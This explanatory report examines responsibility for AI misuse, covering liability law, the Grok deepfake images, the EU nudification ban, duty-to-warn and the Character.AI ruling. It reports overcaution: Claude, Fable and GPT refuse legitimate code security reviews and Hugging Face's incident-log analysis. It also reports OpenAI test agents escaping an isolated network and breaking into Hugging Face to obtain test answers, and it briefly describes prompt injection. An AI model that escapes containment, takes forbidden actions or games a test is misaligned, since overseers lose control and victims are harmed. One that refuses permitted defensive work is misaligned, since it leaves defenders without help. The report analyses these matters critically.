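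Several researchers and defenders have described being blocked. Helton (2026), a security researcher, writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude blocked a request to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a common tool for managing code. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching company Coursera, wanted a security review of OpenWorker, his team's open-source program. He wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead. Ng campaigns for open models and was promoting OpenWorker, but the refusal is hard to defend because Anthropic's guidance, as of October 2026, says any user may look for flaws in their own code.

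Some restrictions have affected AI research. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed its policy after complaints about limits on some machine learning work. The company said the limits did not affect the vast majority of such work and were meant to stop foreign adversaries from, for example, optimising their own chips. Now, when Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Researchers need that notice because otherwise they could publish Opus 4.8's answers as a measurement of Fable 5.

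Biologists probably face the same difficulty, because vaccine developers ask many of the same questions about a virus as people who want to spread it. But most of the detailed public accounts of blocked work come from computer security, so the effect on biology research is still largely inferred. Even in security, these complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### The Hugging Face investigation

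The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that customers normally face. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated network. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

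The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intruder through a system that uses language models to sort its security alerts. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. It needed to know what data the intruder had reached and which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, so that it could replace them. At one minute per entry, a person would need about 283 hours, or 35 working days, to read the log once.

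Hugging Face's security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the log of an attack on the company, but the models refused a large part of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and a request to explain such a command looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or the attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it had to leave the company. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

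Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that safeguards can block a defender when delay is harmful. It also shows that an open-weight model several months behind the best closed ones was good enough for serious investigative work. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would handle attack code, a tendency CAISI had already found in the model.

Soon after the incident, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng called the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. But one successful investigation does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it uses on its public products, so the incident was not a failure of those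 safeguards.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its disclosure said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, put more weight on independence. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia, which sells the chips that open and closed models run on, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools in response. Platformer judged the alliance to be mostly a lobbying effort.

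Defenders of closed models can reply that Hugging Face needed vetted access, not open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes that relaxed safeguards for approved security teams, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in. Anthropic's programme covered Opus at the time, so Hugging Face might well have been able to use Opus for the analysis if it had enrolled beforehand. PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, doubts in its blog post *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* that this would have been enough. The programme left out Fable 5, and some security teams had reported that the relaxed models still blocked them.

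A researcher whom Claude blocked one morning got approval within three hours, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) only sets a target of replying within seven business days, and the whole intrusion lasted about four days. A company would therefore have to apply before it was attacked. If it planned to use an open-weight model instead, it would also have to choose and set one up in advance, as Hugging Face now recommends.

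Vetted access would not have met Hugging Face's need for confidentiality the way open weights did. The log contained live credentials, and using a hosted model means sending them to another company, which keeps the data by default. Vetted access could replace open weights for defenders who can accept that, but a hospital or a bank with stricter rules may have to run the model itself.

### Testers who fear bans and lawsuits

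While Hugging Face was studying an attack on itself, independent testers study the developers' products, often using methods that break the terms of service. For example, they have to ask a chatbot for help with fraud to find out whether it will provide it.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the rules companies use against misuse also discourage independent testing of their models. A company can suspend a tester's account, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit, for example under American laws against unauthorised computer access. Some companies invite researchers to test their models, but this lets the companies choose their own examiners. A researcher who expects to publish something embarrassing has reason to worry about not being invited again.

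They proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for standard reports of flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports on to every developer whose model might share the flaw. Anthropic has since opened a programme through which researchers can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, but a sociologist testing the model for racial bias would need a different channel.

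The legal safe harbour would do little to protect criminals who call themselves researchers, because a court can look at what they did. It would cover someone who reported a flaw privately and harmed nobody, but not someone who used the flaw to empty bank accounts. The US Justice Department has taken a similar approach since 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer crime. It warned that finding flaws in order to extort money would not count as good-faith research, whatever the person called it.

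The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour. A developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious activity is going on, and a tester and a scammer may send identical prompts. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, scammers would claim it too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a fair way to appeal. An appeal seems the better minimum, since it also protects people without institutional connections. The developer can suspend the account first and restore it quickly if the explanation holds up, so an honest tester loses some days of work but a scammer gains little.

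Nobody knows how many tests people have abandoned out of fear. The risk is real, since the terms of service are public and some suspensions are on record, but the size of the effect is disputed. Testers who download an open-weight model have no account to lose, so it is easier for outsiders to criticise an open-weight developer than a closed one.

### Small developers and concentrated power

Rules can also burden people who want to release their own models. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a safety test or legal review costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose the required tests and paperwork cost $500,000. For a company that spends $200 million on training a model, this adds 0.25%. For a university group that spends $2 million, it adds 25%, and the group may decide not to publish. Uncertainty about liability could also discourage publication.

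The usual answer is to exempt less capable models. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei supported mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and noted that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. This kind of exemption would remove most of the burden from groups that train small models from scratch. It might not help a small group that fine-tunes a very capable model, as the software firm in the furniture example did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The firm would have to pay for tests that cost more than its product if every altered version counted as a new model, but exempting all altered versions would let anyone avoid the rule by making a small change. A sensible rule might require new tests only for changes that could make the model more dangerous, but somebody would have to decide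 which changes those are.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models pose less risk than the damage restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. It estimates neither, and the worked example above is only arithmetic. Researchers could measure the effect of a rule by counting releases from small developers before and after it came into force, and comparing them with releases in countries without the rule.

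Restrictions may also leave power with a few companies. If only they can offer the strongest models and nobody else may have the weights, they decide who gets access, at what price, and which values the models reflect. Landay makes this argument, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that keeping some models closed could concentrate power or hinder open science. Some of this has already happened. When security teams apply to Anthropic's programme, Anthropic considers the legal environment they work in and whether they mainly serve military or police customers. For the highest level of access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together. These precautions may be reasonable, but a hospital in another country has no say in them. The Fable 5 order showed that one government can cut off users around the world by instructing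 one company.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that whether a model is too dangerous to publish should depend on testing. The investor Bill Gurley said that Anthropic's position reflects its commercial interest, since open models compete with the ones it sells. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which signed an open letter defending open weights, have commercial interests too. Less concentration of power is not always better, because spreading a dangerous ability widely also gives power to people who would use it against others.

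Publishing weights also reduces concentration less than its supporters often suggest. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, open or closed. In Dunivin's count for 2026, Alibaba's Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in papers that used one model family. Landay warns that if "open" only means "downloadable", the world will have exchanged one set of closed laboratories for another. Being able to download a model still matters, because a laboratory that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Alibaba or any government decides, though it cannot make Alibaba publish the next version.

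## What users and deployers owe

Users and deployers have duties of their own, regardless of how the developer released the model. A laboratory that runs a downloaded model on its own machines decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers. The developer can refuse a request on a hosted service, but the user still chooses to make it.

### Four duties

Everyone who uses a model has a duty not to harm others with it. This applies as much to a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate as to a company that sells such pictures.

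Users also have a duty to check a model's output when other people will rely on it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Someone who asks for a film recommendation can skip the check, because a mistake would waste only their own evening.

Deployers can check a model's output without reading all of it. If the furniture chain sends 10,000 payment reminders a month and its model invents a debt in 0.5% of them, it sends 50 false demands. Staff would need about 83 hours to read every email for 30 seconds, but a simple program could compare the amount in each email with the customer's account and catch most of the errors at almost no cost. The chain would be negligent if it neither read the emails nor ran such a program.

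The third duty is to secure the system around the model. The chain connected its model to a customer database, so a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions to reply with other customers' addresses (an attack called prompt injection). Moonshot, which trained the underlying model, can't restrict its access to the database, but the chain can limit the damage by giving the model only the record of the customer it is writing to.

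The last duty is to disclose the use of AI when people might otherwise be deceived. Kilcher failed to do so when he let his bots pass as people on /pol/. Part of this duty has been law in the European Union since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio) must carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

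A professional deployer owes more care than a private user, mainly because its mistakes affect people who never chose to use the model. The furniture chain's customers can't inspect its system or decide how it handles their data, but the chain can do both, and it can spend some of the money it saves on that work. A private user's mistakes mostly harm that user, who also has little means of testing a model. The EU's AI Act similarly does not apply its duties for deployers to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains.

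Some people fall between private users and companies. A volunteer who sets up a chatbot to answer medication questions for a patients' group earns nothing from it, but the patients may rely on its answers as much as on a company's. The volunteer should check the answers about as carefully as a company would, or not offer the service. Private users can take less care only when nobody else depends on the result, and even then they have a duty not to do harm on purpose.

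### Acceptable use policies and licences

Developers set out some of these duties in acceptable use policies, which prohibit uses such as committing fraud or building weapons. On a hosted service, users accept the policy when they open an account, and the company can close the account if they break the policy. A developer that publishes weights has no accounts to close, so it has to rely mainly on the licence, the legal permission to use, copy and change the model.

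Meta includes its usage policy for the Llama models in the licence. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, also restrict use, and require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions too. Google publishes a separate policy for its Gemma models. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions, but has a usage policy on its website.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page that describes a model and its limits. While 425 models had a stated licence, only 106, or 21.2%, had a reference to an acceptable use policy. More than 60% used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. More popular models did not have more thorough safety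 documentation.

The 21.2% leaves out Alibaba's policy because neither the Qwen model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share to about 40%, but a policy can hardly guide users who are never told about it.

Even a clear policy is hard to enforce once people have copied the weights. Suppose a developer forbids fraud, the software firm fine-tunes the model and publishes its version without the policy, and a scammer downloads that version. Even if the developer finds out, it has to identify the scammer and convince a court that the scammer agreed to a rule they may never have seen. According to Chae and colleagues, American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

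The licence may not be enforceable either. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which protects the work of human authors, and a court might decide that weights produced by a training program don't qualify. A ban in a separate policy can also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 permits such broad use of the model that it may override the ban.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 with the policy attached, and suggest requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading. They also want hosts to remove models that are repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures would help with downloads from the original page, but not with copies that circulate elsewhere. The models would also no longer count as open source, because open-source licenses must allow any use.

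Even a perfectly enforceable usage policy would do little to stop a scammer, who is already breaking the criminal law. Policies work better on people who intend to follow the rules. A bank's lawyers will read the licence before the bank uses a model, and a host can cite a breach of the policy as its reason for taking a model down. Chae and colleagues leave open whether better documents and licences would reduce misuse, and nobody has yet measured this well.

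### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better test of users' responsibility, because xAI ran the model itself and could see what people asked for. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on Musk's social network X could give Grok a photo of a real person and, with a short prompt, have it edit the photo to show them undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, which then spread on X.

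The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. This shows that such images were a large part of what people were using Grok for on X, but not how many of the people in them had consented.

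Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January, X's safety account said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, threatening to punish them for content that the company's own product would make on request.

Within two weeks xAI also changed the product, confirming on 14 January that Grok on X would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, as Delouya and Gold reported in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

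Regulators mostly pursued the company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence, including on how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, and would now decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission also opened an investigation. Minnesota banned AI nudification in May, and xAI sued to block the law days before it was due to take effect. In September, a judge refused for a second time to block it, noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

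Victims sued the company too. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. The case soon moved to federal court, according to her lawyers in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). She alleges that Grok let users alter a photo of her at age 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that other images allegedly showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, as an adult in sexualised positions and in a bikini covered with swastikas. A proposed class action in California also accuses xAI of failing to install safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

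St. Clair sued xAI, the maker of Grok, rather than the users, though they may have been just as much to blame. She would have had to identify each user, perhaps in several countries, and a judgment against one would not have stopped the next. xAI can pay damages and can change Grok for everybody.

### What share each party deserves

X's January statement was right under the tool principle, which blames only the person who chose the harmful use. The users are fully to blame for picking the photos and writing the requests, and in many cases they must have known that the person had not agreed. But Grok is less like a tool than GPT-4chan was. Someone who makes a fake nude with a photo editor has to do the work and then find an audience, whereas Grok did the work and X supplied the audience. X is therefore also to blame, as a photo studio would be if its staff made fake nudes from strangers' pictures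 on request and hung them in the window.

xAI is seriously at fault under the foresight principle. People had been making images that undressed real people for years, so xAI could have expected such requests before it offered the feature, and it certainly knew about them once the complaints began. Refusing them would have burdened honest users only modestly. For example, a clothing shop that wanted to show its own models in swimwear might have had to use another tool for a while.

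Under the control principle, the users are responsible for their requests, xAI for what Grok agreed to make, and X for letting the images spread. xAI and X belonged to the same group, which controlled almost everything except the requests. It had records of who had asked for what, and in January it showed it could restrict the feature within days. The group therefore deserves a large share of the responsibility under either of these principles, but this doesn't reduce the users' responsibility.

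A user who made the same image at home with an open-weight model would be just as guilty, but the developer would be responsible only for choices it made before releasing the model, such as whether to remove sexual images from the training data.

### The EU ban on nudification

The European Union has now written a similar division into law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, treats the parties as follows.

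| Party | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider (whoever puts the system on the market) | The system is meant to make such material, or people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so and it lacks adequate safeguards |
| Professional deployer | It uses a system for the purpose of making such material; accidents do not count |
| Private individual | The AI Act's duties do not apply, but national criminal law does |

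A general image tool is therefore legal even if it could make such pictures, as long as its safeguards are good enough. These can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. William Fry notes that a provider relying only on its terms of use would probably struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate, so a warning like X's would not be enough.

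Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it. On the first day, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. App stores and search engines can make these apps harder to find even when regulators can't reach the developer.

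For images of adults, the ban applies to realistic ones that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit acts. The regulation expressly excludes partly nude images that do neither, so it probably doesn't cover many pictures of women in bikinis, including some of those St. Clair complained of. The part of the ban on child sexual abuse material has its own definition.

Its effect on open-weight models is also uncertain. Providers must guard against foreseeable ways of bypassing their safeguards without "significant technical modification". If someone does bypass them, what the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example. A developer may therefore avoid responsibility when someone retrains its model on thousands of nude images. But it is unclear whether removing a model's refusals cheaply in an afternoon counts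 as significant modification. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

### Punishing users

Governments can also punish the people who misuse models. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump directed prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. This approach is attractive to supporters of open research because it puts the burden on criminals and leaves everyone else free to use the models.

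But punishment deters people only if they think they might be caught. Suppose a hacker expects to earn $50,000 from a break-in and would pay $1 million to avoid the likely prison sentence. If the chance of conviction is 1%, the expected penalty is only $10,000, so the crime still looks worthwhile. Doubling the sentence might increase the expected penalty to $20,000, while raising the chance of conviction to 6% would increase it to $60,000. Criminals seldom calculate this precisely, but criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

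The chance that someone who misuses a model will be caught and punished varies greatly. Police can often identify a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate, because the victim knows the suspects and the pictures circulate at school. Someone who uses Grok leaves a record with X that police can request. A hacker who runs an open-weight model on a server rented under a false name leaves much less evidence, and may live in a country such as Russia, which does not extradite its own citizens. Prosecutors can still seize servers and money, or arrest suspects who travel, but the threat of punishment is weakest against the skilled and organised offenders whom governments fear most.

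Punishment also comes after the harm. A prison sentence can't remove every copy of an image, and the threat of one does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack. Somebody else has to prevent those harms. Prosecutors also shouldn't treat every hacking prompt as a crime, or the new priority could frighten the security researchers who already worry about lawsuits.

### When a provider sees a user planning violence

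A company that runs a model sometimes learns about a possible attack before anyone else. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a lawsuit described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, including six children, and then herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the attack.

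By November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 suits from survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs say that company leaders overruled safety staff who considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the police. They also allege that OpenAI was protecting its public image. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI says that its policy is to notify the police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others, and that it concluded this case did not meet that threshold. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

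American law does not usually require people to warn others about a stranger's violent plans. The best-known exception comes from the Tarasoff case, in which a patient at the University of California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. In 1976 California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, the husband of a victim, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty.

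On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argued that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. It also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The court is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia on 17 December. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI is also fighting suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

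The missing school matters for the comparison with therapists, because in Tarasoff the psychologist could work out who was in danger. It matters less for the moral question. Police can investigate a credible threat without knowing the target, and can find out things a company can't, such as whether the person has guns. If the plaintiffs are right about what the staff concluded, OpenAI had specific knowledge of one person, which is very different from knowing that a few of its many users will be violent. Closing the account was also a poor substitute for a warning. It stopped ChatGPT from helping through that account, but OpenAI also lost sight of her. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones, in *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), that attackers often get around such restrictions and keep planning. Nobody can know whether a police visit eight months earlier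 would have prevented the shooting.

A broad duty to warn would greatly reduce users' privacy. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones, including novelists and people with violent thoughts they will never act on. If the company reported everyone flagged, over 99% of the reports would be wrong. If trained staff first read the conversations, cleared 99% of the harmless users and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, the company would report about 905 people, of whom 405 would be real threats. The police could handle that number far more easily, but strangers would have read the private conversations of about 50,000 harmless people.

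Some people in distress would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it might lead to a police visit. In some countries the visit itself could be dangerous, and a government could treat criticism of its leaders as a threat. Conversations can also become public. On 3 December the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chats with only narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

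A narrower duty seems reasonable, under which a company would have to tell the police when trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible threat of serious violence, even if it can't identify the victim or the date. But a company could avoid this duty by never reviewing conversations, so large hosted services would also need some minimum duty to watch for threats, which would bring back some of the loss of privacy. Neither duty would help against someone who plans an attack with an open-weight model on their own computer, because no company sees those conversations.

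## How liability law divides the cost of harm

The Tumbler Ridge families can probably recover little from the killer's estate, so they are asking a court to make OpenAI pay. Liability law determines when one party must compensate another for harm. Its main purpose is to compensate victims, but a company that expects to pay for a harm also has a financial reason to prevent it.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

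To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and caused the harm as a result. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under his test, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would avoid. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a $1,000 lock would prevent a 5% chance of a $50,000 theft, it avoids $2,500 in expected harm, and the owner should buy it.

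Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting, and most states apply some form of it to companies that sell defective products. A defect can be a fault in one item, a missing warning, or a design that makes every item unsafe. To decide whether a design is defective, courts often compare its dangers with the cost of a safer alternative, which is similar to Hand's test.

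This comparison is hard to make for a language model. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so it is hard to say what the safer design would have been. Victims can avoid some of this difficulty by basing their claims on a simpler defect, such as a missing age check.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that test, xAI should bear the cost of the Grok images, and the furniture chain should bear the cost if its model invents debts. The chain can compare each email with the customer's account for almost nothing, while Moonshot would have to retrain a model with trillions of parameters.

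Calabresi's idea takes some care to apply when the harm is a crime. The hacker could always have avoided the harm most cheaply, by not attacking, but hackers don't respond much to the threat of a lawsuit. We therefore have to look for whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply among those who do respond. That could be the model's developer or the company that left a known flaw unpatched for six months.

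### When someone else commits the crime

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to make one party pay for a crime that someone else chose to commit. The defendant can argue that it had no duty to protect the victim from a stranger. It can also argue that the crime was an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the legal connection between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The second argument usually fails if the risk of such a crime was the reason for taking care. For example, a guard who forgets to lock a warehouse can't escape liability by arguing that the thief chose to steal.

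Two American cases show how much liability for someone else's crime depends on control. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a tenant was assaulted in the hallway of her apartment building. The landlord knew about earlier crimes there and had let security decline, and the court held that the landlord owed tenants reasonable protection. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no general duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained guns, because the makers' connection to the shootings was too remote and they had little control over the criminals. Congress has since shielded the gun industry from most suits of this kind.

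A company that runs a chatbot is in some ways like the landlord, since it can see how people use its service and can cut them off. An open-weight developer is more like the gun maker, but that comparison would help it less if it had skipped an easy precaution before release or had built the model for a harmful purpose, as Kilcher did.

Victims can also claim that a company aided and abetted the crime. They usually have to show that the company knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul, partly because the group had used the same services that social media companies offered to everyone. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download could make the same argument.

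### How liability can deter too little and too much

Suppose a developer has decided to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million. A $2 million precaution would halve the chance and avoid $5 million in expected harm, so under Hand's test the developer should take it.

A developer that will have to pay for all the harm has the same reason to take the precaution, because spending $2 million saves it $5 million. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, spending $2 million saves it only $1 million, so it will do better to skip the precaution. A developer might expect to pay so little because many victims never learn which model the criminal used or cannot afford to sue. In this example, the developer will take the precaution only if it expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm.

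Now suppose the developer has not yet decided whether to release. The model would give the public $10 million in benefit, including $1 million that the developer keeps as profit before paying for precautions or damages. With the precaution, society gains $3 million ($10 million in benefit, minus $2 million for the precaution and $5 million in remaining expected harm). Without it, the benefit and the expected harm cancel out. The developer, however, compares its costs only with its own $1 million:

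| Rule | Developer's expected result with the precaution | Without the precaution | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Loses $1 million | Gains $1 million | Releases without the precaution |
| Liable for a fifth of any harm | Loses $2 million | Loses $1 million | Withholds the model |
| Liable only if negligent | Loses $1 million | Loses $9 million | Withholds the model |
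| Liable for all harm | Loses $6 million | Loses $9 million | Withholds the model |

None of these rules leads to the best outcome, a release with the precaution. Adjusting the developer's share doesn't help either, because the developer will release the model only if its share is below 10% and take the precaution only if its share is above 40%. This happens because the developer pays for harm to other people but can't charge them for most of the benefit. Under the negligence rule, a public grant of slightly more than $1 million towards the precaution would lead to the best outcome. With liability for all harm, the grant would have to exceed $6 million.

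The example also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. A court applying Hand's test after a disaster would have to estimate how likely it had seemed beforehand, and people tend to think that whatever happened was easy to predict.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most detailed American ruling so far on who pays for harm involving a chatbot concerned the death of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented people, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google.

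In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would support a case, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had caused Setzer's death.

The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. American courts also generally don't treat ideas or words as products, which is why lawsuits against the makers of violent games over real violence have failed. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Design and expression will often be hard to separate. If a chatbot flatters a suicidal user, its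 words cause the harm, but the company may have trained it to flatter.

The defendants also claimed that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

On negligence, she rejected the theory that the company had taken Setzer into its custody, as a hospital does with a patient. But she found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. This reasoning combines the foresight and control principles. It could make claims harder for victims of open-weight models, since a developer can argue that it had no control by the time the harm occurred. Victims would answer that it had control when it decided to publish.

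The claim against Google matters to anyone who supplies technology for somebody else's product. The founders developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google later provided the company with computing power and paid to license its model. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Google denied doing either.

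Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But the claim could continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology, along with computing services without which the app could not exist. Conway also let Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies proceed, because internal Google research, if it showed what Garcia alleged, could mean that Google knew the product was defective.

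The first part of that ruling is only partly reassuring for open-weight developers. Publishing weights differs from publishing a method because a company that downloads the weights puts the developer's own file into its product. If a defect in that file hurts someone, the developer looks more like a component supplier than a company that publishes research.

In July 2025, Conway refused to clear the way for an immediate appeal (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The case then settled before the court decided whether the claims were true (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

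### The suits against OpenAI

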